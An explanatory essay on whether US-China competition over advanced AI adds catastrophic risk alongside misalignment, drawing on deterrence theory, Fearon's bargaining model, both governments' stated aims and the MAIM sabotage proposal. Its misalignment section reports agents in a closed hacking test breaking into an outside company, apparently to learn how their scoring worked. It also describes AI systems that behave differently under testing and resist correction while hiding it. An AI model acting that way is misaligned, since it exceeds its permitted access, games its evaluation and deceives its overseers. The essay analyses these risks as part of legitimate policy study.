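# Great-power competition over AI as a catastrophic risk, compared with misalignment

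## Two ways AI could lead to catastrophe

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems to do work that otherwise requires human thought. The United States and China lead the field, and many American politicians and executives describe the two countries as being in a race. The most advanced systems that such a race might produce carry two dangers. People could lose control of a system because it pursues aims they never meant it to have, or the contest to build it could lead to war between nuclear-armed states. Few scholars have studied the two dangers together. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that specialists in international relations have written overwhelmingly about "narrow" AI, which works only within particular domains.

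Three outcomes count as catastrophes. The first is extinction, the death of every human being. The second is a permanent loss of human control, in which people survive but can never again correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The third is a war that kills a large share of humanity, even if the survivors rebuild and keep control of AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Only the impossible cases are permanent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same definition and adds that even permanent loss of control will not always end in extinction, because people might live on in a dystopia or at the margins of a world that no longer needs them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points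 out that people could also lose control without an AI system taking charge, if AI caused enough disruption.

### Misalignment

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment arises because it is hard to tell a machine what one wants. In reinforcement learning, a central method of training, developers score the system's behaviour, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The score is a proxy for what the developers want and usually tracks it, but a capable system may find ways to raise the score that nobody had in mind. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran what was meant to be a closed test of its agents' hacking skills. During the test, the agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation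 that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Rendall and colleagues cite the case as evidence that AI systems already break rules knowingly in the pursuit of reward.

The graver worry is about systems more capable than people. Training rewards good behaviour, but many different goals can produce that behaviour, so a system might behave well only until its circumstances change. Testing is a weak safeguard because the leading systems can often tell a test from real use and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly. A system could harm people without being hostile to them, for example by consuming resources they depend on. Whatever its goal, it would be more likely to achieve it if it had more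 power and nobody could switch it off, which gives it a reason to resist correction and to hide that it is doing so. In this way misalignment, a fault in the system, could lead to people losing control of it. How likely this is remains disputed. Some philosophers expect a sufficiently intelligent system to arrive at sound moral values unaided, though Rendall and colleagues reply that it could recognise such values and still not act on them. Rose Hadshar (2023), in *A review of the evidence for existential risk from AI via misaligned power-seeking*, found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that there is none.

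### AGI, superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. A few researchers hold that it already exists, and many others expect it within a decade. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It might follow AGI quickly, because AI research is itself a cognitive task. A system that is good at it could help build a better system, which could then help build an even better one. Writers on the subject call this loop an intelligence explosion. Sceptics answer that procurement, production and the need to change how people work slow down even brilliant ideas.

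States want a lead in AI for the power it might give them. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes it as enough military superiority to effectively take over the world, and questions whether anyone should seek it, since advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own. It requires far more than better weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes such a "strategic monopoly" from lesser superweapons, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure. That weapon would give its owner a sweeping advantage but leave the victim's nuclear missiles intact.

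*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for AI to give one country a decisive military advantage. First, the initial developer's military power would have to increase suddenly. If it grew gradually, rivals could build their own systems and keep up, or see what was coming and interfere. AGI might well develop gradually, with the gains going to whichever countries spread it best through their economies, much as in the Industrial Revolution. Second, the system must be able to defeat nuclear deterrents. A country that can still destroy its rival's cities is not at that rival's mercy, however far behind it is in computing.

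### Nuclear deterrence and the security dilemma

Deterrence means preventing an act by making it look futile or too harmful to whoever commits it. Nuclear deterrence relies almost entirely on the threat of harm.

A full nuclear first strike destroys the forces the victim would use to retaliate. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, used "first-strike capability" in this sense in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), and said that the United States must never let another country acquire it. A country can defend against such a strike by making sure that enough of its weapons would survive. McNamara listed 1,000 underground missile launchers, 41 submarines carrying 656 launchers, most of them hidden at sea at any moment, and about 600 long-range bombers, some 40 per cent of them on high alert. The alert forces carried more than 2,200 weapons. McNamara estimated that 400 of these, delivered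 on the Soviet Union, would have destroyed over a third of its population and half its industry. Enough would therefore have remained even after a surprise attack that knocked out four in every five. Forces that would survive an attack and could still devastate the attacker are called a second-strike capability. An opponent that believes these forces exist and would be used knows that a first strike would lead to its own destruction.

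The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written for the fiscal year 1968 budget, estimated that without the defences then planned, a Soviet attack could kill more than 100 million Americans, half the population. Even if the United States struck first, in 1971, Soviet retaliation could kill 28 per cent of Americans. When each side has a second-strike capability, neither gains by striking first, a condition called mutually assured destruction (MAD).

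Two countries can be safer because neither can protect its people from retaliation. A government that cannot win by firing first has no reason to hurry in a crisis, and its opponent, knowing this, has less reason to hurry too. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) adds that a state can protect its retaliatory forces for much less than a rival must spend to threaten them, so both can be secure at once. This restraint depends on both sides being vulnerable. If one side found a way to shield itself, or to locate every hidden submarine, its rival's threat to retaliate would lose its force, and the rival would have a motive to act before the work was finished.

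MAD also does not settle disputes over interests beyond the defence of a state's own territory, and these become tests of which government will run the greater risk. In his memorandum, McNamara judged that a surprise attack in normal times was especially unlikely and that nuclear war was more likely to grow out of a crisis or a limited war.

Jervis's article is best known for describing the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. The dilemma arises because no higher authority can enforce states' promises, and because a government that wants only peace today cannot bind its successors. His example is the naval rivalry before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could seize German colonies and cut off German trade. Germany built up its own fleet, and the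 British foreign secretary warned the king that German naval superiority would allow the German army to conquer Britain. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later assessment of Jervis's argument, credits him with explaining how states with compatible aims can still end up at war.

According to Jervis, the security dilemma is less severe when defence has an advantage over attack, and when defensive weapons are visibly different from offensive ones. AI largely fails the second condition because it is a general-purpose technology. The same data centre could train a model for hospitals or for the military. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, found that scholars tend to avoid calling the whole competition an arms race, mainly because AI is general-purpose. AI is also harder to count than missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two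 governments may reach different views of who is ahead.

Jervis argues that the security dilemma depends most on how badly a state would be hurt if it trusted a rival that then cheated. States that could survive being cheated can wait and see. He cites the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets built the bomb first. Governments that believe AI will confer a decisive strategic advantage are in the advocates' position, whether or not the belief is true.

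### From competition to catastrophe

Great-power competition, meaning rivalry between the most powerful states, could lead to catastrophe through war over AI, weaker safety work that makes misalignment more likely, or domination by the winner.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger of war follows from the racing countries' own premise that superintelligence would cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. If that is true, a country whose adversary is close to building superintelligence faces a threat to its survival and has to act before the system works. It might launch a preventive attack, meant to stop the rival from becoming stronger later, starting with cyber operations or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories in the hope that the fighting would stay limited. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose to turn the threat of sabotage into a stable form of deterrence, which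 they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

Rendall and colleagues see two reasons to doubt that a government would go so far. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it seems unlikely that either country would attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they expect the danger to rise sharply if a rival's systems were visibly improving themselves. A war could also start without a strike on a laboratory. Faster automation of military decisions would leave leaders less time to think, and a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which the two powers might fight over anyway.

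Competition can also lead to catastrophe in a less dramatic way, by weakening safety work. Building AGI is quicker and easier without regard to safety, so a developer in a hurry has less time for alignment research and is tempted to spend its money and staff elsewhere. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes and for rivals to share methods of control. Some of this pressure exists without any contest between states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that commercial competition may already force companies to choose between faster releases and efforts to reduce risk. National rivalry adds to the pressure and provides an argument against regulation, that domestic rules help the enemy.

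Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more careful version of that argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), writing that a healthy American lead would leave time to slow down at the critical moment and work on alignment. The claim is coherent, but it requires a large lead that is safe from attack and a government willing to give up part of it. Katzke and Futerman see a conflict between these requirements, because a rival has less reason to attack if it believes it can still catch up, but then the race is close and the safety margin disappears. They add that a jump in capability abrupt enough to give one state a decisive advantage would also leave very little time to develop methods of control.

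Domination would occur if someone won the race and kept control of the system. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes that the winner could use a decisive strategic advantage to shut down every other AI programme by force. The few people in command of the system, whether in a company or a security agency, would also hold an overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, and Katzke and Futerman think a successful coup would become far more likely. A permanent dictatorship maintained by AI that remained under human control would be terrible, but it might not count as a catastrophe in the strict sense, because no AI system would have escaped its operators and perhaps few people would have died. It would count if the winner's conquests killed a large share of humanity, or if the system that kept the winner in power later proved to be misaligned.

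Either danger can also arise without the other. A single company with no foreign competitor could train a system on a bad proxy and lose control of it. War could occur without a misaligned system, because a superintelligence that did exactly what its government ordered might frighten a rival more than an unreliable one. The rivalry between the United States and China therefore accounts only for the risk it adds, which is the probability of catastrophe with the competition minus the probability without it. That difference excludes the risk from a misaligned system that somebody would have built anyway and from a war over Taiwan that would have broken out without advanced AI.

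The size of the risk from great-power competition over AI depends on what the United States and China want from AI, and whether either is trying to reach superintelligence first. It also depends on whether deterrence would restrain them, as it restrained the nuclear powers, if one of them seemed about to succeed. Finally, it depends on how much their rivalry raises the chance of a war or of an AI system that nobody can control.

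## What the United States and China say they want from AI

A government might want superior AI for any of four reasons: to destroy a rival, to dominate a rival by being able to dictate its choices while leaving it in existence, merely to avoid being dominated itself, or to gain wealth and prestige, which it could do without harming anyone. The same research programme could serve all four aims, so outsiders cannot infer a government's purpose from the number of data centres it has.

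What governments say is some evidence of what they want, but leaders have reason to hide aggressive aims from foreigners and to exaggerate foreign threats at home. Their statements deserve more weight when they match policies that require sacrifices.

Neither government has said that it wants AI in order to destroy the other. The most aggressive ideas come from outside government. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to stay well ahead, partly to have more time for safety work, and then to oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues point out that this plan assumes Washington could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. Overthrowing a government is domination rather than destruction, but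 the distinction may not matter to Beijing.

### American aims

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but does not set policy, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The original Manhattan Project began during the Second World War out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and it gave the United States a nuclear monopoly for four years. The comparison therefore fits a state seeking dominance or one trying to prevent a rival's.

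In one of his first acts after returning to office in 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the need to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July under the title "Winning the Race", opens by claiming that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI.

"Dominance" could mean control over other countries or a commanding share of the market. The plan's measures mostly suggest market share. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the administration wanted to remove regulatory barriers, discourage individual states from regulating AI, build infrastructure faster and buy more AI for the government, especially for the Department of Defense. David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", gave a measurable definition of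 victory. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, quote him as saying that the United States wins if 80 per cent of the world uses the American "tech stack" (the chips, data centres, models and software that build on one another) and loses if 80 per cent uses China's. Because this definition concerns market share, a country could lose and still govern itself.

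The fear of Chinese dominance mattered more under President Biden. In October 2022 his administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. According to Transformer, senior officials later began to take seriously the ideas that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would bring a decisive strategic advantage. Anyone who believes all three would consider stopping China more important than any sale.

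But these beliefs also make it hard to separate defence from domination, because the surest way to stop a rival from winning such a race is to win it first. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described a possible outcome in which a group of allied countries would build powerful AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then share in the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, or face a superior military equipped with AI. Amodei does not speak for the US government, although Transformer lists him among the people who pushed these ideas in Washington.

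In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development. Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. He also insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. In these remarks he did not say what the winner would gain. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that hasty regulation would make the United States lose the race to China, which would threaten every American. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. Johnson and Cruz were describing dangers to the United States, but an official in Beijing could easily take their remarks as a threat to China.

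American policy on chip exports does not fit a race to AGI. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, writes in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the administration believed "good enough" chips would earn money for American companies and entrench American standards without endangering the American lead. The sale makes sense if winning means that the world runs on American technology, but if AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, it would be reckless to sell the main input to the only serious rival.

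The decision may also reflect disagreement within the administration. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that AGI is imminent a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved. Chip sellers lobbied against the controls, while Anthropic wanted tighter ones. Rendall and colleagues conclude only that the United States has not consistently behaved as though it were racing. American policy combines a commercial aim with a fear of Chinese dominance, and the balance between them depends on how seriously the officials in charge take superintelligence.

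### Chinese aims

In 2017 China's State Council published its "New Generation AI Development Plan", which set the goal of China becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing a race began with this plan, though it contains little about what China would do with its leadership.

Later Chinese plans focus on using AI in the economy. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, aims to spread AI through different industries, most urgently to raise growth and cope with an ageing population. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in it. The 15th Five-Year Plan, of March 2026, contains a cautious promise to "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese phrase for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is also closer to "general-purpose AI" and suggests wide use more than superhuman ability.

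Xi Jinping described AI in similar terms in July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he was attending for the first time. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) placed AI in a line of inventions running from the steam engine through electricity to the internet. In the Chinese text, which People's Daily (2026) printed the next day, he called AI a new engine of world economic growth and an accelerator in the shift from old sources of growth to new ones. He said AI was moving from the "digital world" into the "physical world", and listed upgrading traditional industries and building up emerging ones as tasks. China's AI-related industries were worth more than one trillion yuan in 2025, according to The Nation's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026).

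Xi also spoke about safety in Shanghai, where he asked how people were to get along with thinking machines. In June he had warned of a "loss of control" of the technology. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency, reports that he stressed that AI must always remain under human control. The Nation adds that he compared AI to a powerful horse that still needs a rider. A government that believed this would have its own reason to avoid rushing recklessly, but human control is easy to endorse in public, and endorsing it does not commit China to going slowly. Like many senior American officials, the Chinese government has rejected calls for a slowdown. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told CBS News that Beijing regards the idea as an American effort to assert technological dominance.

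Xi's speech also showed that suspicion. He urged countries to oppose "overstretching" the concept of national security in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. He also objected to technological barriers and restrictions on supply chains, terms that fairly describe the American export controls. This suggests that China wants to keep the United States from deciding how far China may develop.

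China also wants international standing. Xi announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization of 29 nations, based in Shanghai. ul Khaliq (2026), in *China's Xi calls for 'secure, controllable' AI as competition with US grows*, quotes him as saying that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo performance. China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, sees this diplomacy as a challenge to American dominance of the field. This influence would be valuable to China whether or not anyone ever builds superintelligence.

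A leader would be very unlikely to announce a bid for supremacy in a keynote to foreign guests. Xi's speech is good evidence of how China wants others to see it, but China's spending and organisation are better evidence of what it is trying to build.

### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, has argued that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Kristy Loke report in The Wire China that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and see current methods as a promising but probably inadequate step towards it. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and there is no sign of a large investment in a Manhattan-style project. A reform resolution that Xi helped to draft in 2024 led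 to a law promising private companies stronger protection, which suggests that the state may be loosening its hold on the economy, whereas a crash programme would require tighter control.

The other half of the argument is that American technology companies and investors have invoked competition with China to seek government money and oppose regulation. A Transformer article, which draws on research by its author with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, traces this through a decade of lobbying. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned the Senate that restrictions on innovations such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind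 Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to tell Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead.

The story of an AI race has been useful to the people who tell it, which is a reason to check it but doesn't prove it false. Company interests also don't fully explain its success. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) finds that talk of a cold war over AI comes largely from officials and commentators who treat AI as a security matter because it has both civilian and military uses. These officials could have come up with the idea of a race without Silicon Valley's help.

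China's conduct mostly supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. The government has made no concerted effort to centralize control of the country's computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for any serious, large-scale state effort to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues observe that neither country has shown the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. American companies also spend far more. According to Brookings, an American think tank, Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest over $53 billion in three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone and the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

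It is harder to know whether China chose to concentrate on factories and robots or had to because it lacked chips and money. American firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 per cent, by Kahl's figures. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less money it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale. The Council on Foreign Relations says China pursues its strategy "by choice or by necessity". If China cannot win a race, it has good reason to say that it is not in one. If it obtained many more chips and still put them into factories and hospitals, that would be much stronger evidence about its aims than its present restraint.

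Other evidence suggests that there is Chinese interest in AGI. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said that they want to build it. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Kahl and Mitre put the best Chinese models only months behind the American ones. China's emphasis on robots is also ambiguous. Several prominent Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, the country's only Turing Award winner, believe that AGI must have a body and act in the physical world, and anyone who holds that view would see funding for robots as funding for AGI.

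The Chinese government does not appear to be running a crash programme to reach superintelligence, as Ó hÉigeartaigh argues. But "almost entirely" is too strong a description of where the race story came from, because Beijing set the 2030 goal and Chinese companies announced their own ambitions. It is also unclear from the record what China's leaders would do if they became convinced that superintelligence was close, and the American story might help to convince them. When the Action Plan appeared in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that its opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards.

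### What winning could mean

The case for an all-out race assumes that the race has an end. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, summarises the premise of Washington's strategy as a contest for AGI in which whoever gets there first gains a permanent advantage. Kahl and Mitre, who is at the research organisation RAND, think this picture leaves out most of the competition, in which they count five races.

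The race to innovate is the familiar race to build the most capable AI systems, which American companies narrowly lead. Kahl and Mitre warn that being first may matter less as these systems become easier to get, and that whoever uses them best will then win.

China is said to have a structural advantage in the race to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, because the state requires civilian and military industry to work together. American agencies buy slowly and lack early access to the newest models. The race to use AI throughout the economy depends on factories as much as software. China leads the world in installing industrial robots and has "dark factories" that run day and night without workers. American companies are stronger in software, but the prospect of mass unemployment could make rapid automation politically dangerous in the United States.

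Sacks was referring to the race to build the world's AI infrastructure. American investors prefer rich partner countries, and China has moved into poorer ones with subsidised systems that are good enough. Kahl and Mitre fear that surveillance and censorship will spread with these systems.

They call the last contest a race to the bottom, in which each side cuts corners on safety to keep up with the other. Neither side could want the results, which are accidental escalation, misuse by terrorists and loss of control.

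A country could be ahead in some of these races and behind in others for decades. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, Kahl considers an "asymmetric" bipolarity the most plausible result, with American firms keeping the most advanced services while Chinese firms spread cheaper technology around the world and put AI into machines and infrastructure. A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reaches a similar view even assuming that American laboratories build superintelligence first. Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely, so unless the advantage were immediately decisive, the United States would lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb.

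If there is no finish line, winning might mean a large share of the market, as it did for Sacks. It might also mean prestige. Hatz cites Barnhart (2022), which used the Space Race to show how prestige drives technological competition between states and suggested a parallel with the present rivalry. The Moon landing was a clear finish line, but reaching it did not let the United States give the Soviet Union orders. Winning might also mean staying strong enough that nobody else can dictate terms, which both countries could do at once.

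These aims are all milder than conquest, so someone might conclude that the danger of war is small as long as both governments hold to them.

### Why limited aims can still lead to war

James Fearon's article "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) gives the standard reason to doubt that conclusion. Fearon, an American political scientist, asked why rational governments would ever fail to reach a peaceful settlement. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so before almost any war there is some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose that two states dispute a prize worth 1, that each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and that the war would cause each of them losses worth 0.1. Each can expect 0.4 from fighting, so any peaceful division that gives both of them more than 0.4 leaves both better off.

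Fearon gave two main explanations for war, and neither requires hatred or a wish to conquer. The first is that a government may have private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it. With AI, it might hide its best systems to protect them from theft, or exaggerate them to win concessions, so its rival could not safely trust what it saw. Rendall and colleagues add that a cyberattack might have compromised one side's defences without its knowledge. Both sides could then enter a confrontation expecting to win.

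His other answer is the commitment problem, which is that a state cannot bind itself not to exploit power it will have later. This problem can lead even fully informed states to fight. Suppose the same two states are contesting a prize worth 1 each year, and war would lower each side's payoff by 0.1 a year. One state is in decline. It would win with probability 0.5 if it attacked today, but with probability only 0.1 from next year on.

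Attacking now gives the declining state 0.5 minus 0.1, or 0.4 a year. Its rival would like to avoid this and can offer concessions, but even the whole prize is worth only 1 this year. From next year, the rival could win a war with probability 0.9. Fighting would then be worth 0.9 minus 0.1, or 0.8 a year, to the rival, so it would never settle for less. The declining state can therefore expect at most 0.2 a year after the first year.

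| What the declining state gets | First year | Each later year | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Peace on the best terms it can expect | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| A binding promise of equal shares | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

The declining state attacks because war is worth 4.0 to each state, and not attacking is worth only 2.8 to it. Both states would have preferred a binding promise of equal shares, which is worth 5.0 to each. The rising state may make that promise sincerely, but the declining state already knows that next year the rising state will be able to get 0.8 instead of 0.5, and that no court will stop it.

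The example assumes that a single war settles who holds the prize for all ten years and that the war's costs last just as long. It also assumes that a gain in the tenth year counts as much as one in the first, and that neither state is averse to risk. The states agree about the odds and can divide the prize however they like, and the shift in power is certain unless there is a war.

Changing the numbers can reverse the result. If the declining state looked only three years ahead, it would get 1.4 from peace and 1.2 from war. It would also do better to wait if war reduced each side's payoff by more than about 0.16 a year. For war to be the better choice, it would have to be at least two-thirds sure that the shift was coming, if the odds would otherwise stay even. And if its chance of victory fell by 0.05 a year instead of dropping all at once, the rising state could always offer it enough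 to keep the peace.

The damage from war is the most important of these for the United States and China, because a nuclear exchange would do each of them harm far greater than 0.16 of anything they might gain. The logic of the example applies to them only if an attacker expects the fighting to stay limited, or believes that a future without war would be nearly as bad as a nuclear war. A sceptic about superintelligence would not expect a large shift in power, or a sudden one, so the commitment problem is most dangerous among officials who accept the finish-line story.

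Neither state in the example wants to destroy or even dominate the other. The rising state may want only wealth, and the declining one may want only to avoid living on its rival's terms. Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought preventive wars out of this kind of fear. Because the United States leads in chips, China would be more likely to see itself as the declining state, although an American official who expected China to overtake the United States could reason the same way.

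Export controls make the problem worse by lowering China's expectations of its own future strength. Selling China the H200 chip eases the problem by raising those expectations, but it also helps China compete.

If anyone could devise a binding deal, it would remove the motive for war. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI itself might help states make binding commitments and monitor agreements. But states would get that help only once AGI, the technology both sides feared, existed. Beijing said the two presidents agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, but these talks do not bind either country to share anything.

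## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states that cannot make binding promises to each other about AI could still restrain each other by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under their scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name recalls mutually assured destruction, and critics have mostly attacked that comparison.

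### The case for MAIM

Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and China is not. If the Americans keep control of the system, they can use it to develop new weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including a way to disable China's nuclear forces, and China has only their promise not to use those weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. If the Americans lose control of the system, it threatens China as much as it threatens the United States. China therefore has a reason to stop the project whether or not it expects the Americans to keep control.

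The same reasoning applies if China leads. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes the United States threatening cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and adds that Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of getting the technology first, might make the same threat against an American project. A country that cannot compete has nothing to lose if every country's projects are vulnerable.

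Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. AI systems, which now help human researchers, would design their successors with hardly any human involvement. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the scheme, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call a recursion the most plausible way for a small lead to become an overwhelming one. Because people would supervise it so little, it is also a plausible way to lose control, and even the leading country's allies would have grounds for alarm.

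A state also needs the means to stop a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

The possible attacks escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as interfering with a training run so that it produces a poor model. The more severe options are open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly gives the other side several chances to back down, and the attacker may find that a mild method is enough.

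*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, lists in more detail what China could do. The options include hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, assassinating leading researchers and firing conventional missiles at data centres. At the extreme, China could explode nuclear weapons high above the United States, producing an electromagnetic pulse that would destroy electronics across the country. Delaney thinks China would be far less likely to use the severe methods than the mild ones.

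Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to make this kind of deterrence less dangerous. Governments should tell each other which projects would provoke them and how they would respond, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a general war. They should build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill few people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that a rival might take for preparations to seize dominance. They should also make their projects easier to inspect, for example with technology that verifies where chips are and with AI that helps inspectors examine data centres. Better inspection would also reduce the risk that somebody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services.

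MAIM holds that powerful states can already cripple each other's AI projects and will want to do so if one of them pulls far enough ahead. It also proposes that they preserve this mutual vulnerability and agree on rules for it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complained that the original paper did not separate this description from the proposal, and a defender of the paper conceded in a comment below their article that it could have been clearer.

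The distinction matters because an objection to one claim may not apply to the other. Showing that sabotage would be dangerous, for example, does not show that governments will refrain from it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many complaints about MAIM are really about racing to superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack each other whether or not anyone had published a theory about it. This defends the description well, but the proposal needs a further argument that threats of sabotage would be less dangerous once governments had openly adopted them as policy.

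### How MAIM differs from MAD

Unlike MAD, in which a country retaliates after an attack, MAIM involves disabling a project before it succeeds, when it may not yet have harmed anyone.

A frightened government can wait if it has secure retaliatory forces, but one that relies on sabotage may lose its chance by waiting. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), three researchers at RAND, made this point in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, soon after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared. According to Mazarr's later summary, they argued that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could then prevent the attack.

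*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to contrast nuclear deterrence with deterrence in a race for AGI. In its nuclear case, a first strike has a probability π of destroying the victim's forces and winning the attacker a prize worth V. If the strike fails, the attacker suffers damage D from retaliation. Ignoring the cost of the strike itself, attacking is worthwhile only if V exceeds (1 − π)D/π. With a 10 per cent chance of success, the prize would have to be worth more than nine times the damage. Surer or more destructive retaliation raises the threshold. The paper assumes that a country with AGI under its control would dominate the loser in every field, so the loser could not credibly threaten to strike back. If that is right, no threat of retaliation protects a country that has already lost the race, so it must act before then.

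| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance, above all through autonomous AI research |
| Visibility | Usually clear in time to respond | Partial, through chips, data centres and spying |
| Effect of the response | Near-certain devastation | Probably delay, of uncertain length |
| Attribution | Usually clear | Easy to obscure |
| What follows | The attacker's own destruction | Anything from a protest to nuclear war |
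| Duration | As long as retaliatory forces can survive an attack | Until AI projects become too hard to find or damage |

In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr says that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But they think it is a mistake to judge MAIM by MAD's conditions, which have often come under strain without causing a nuclear war.

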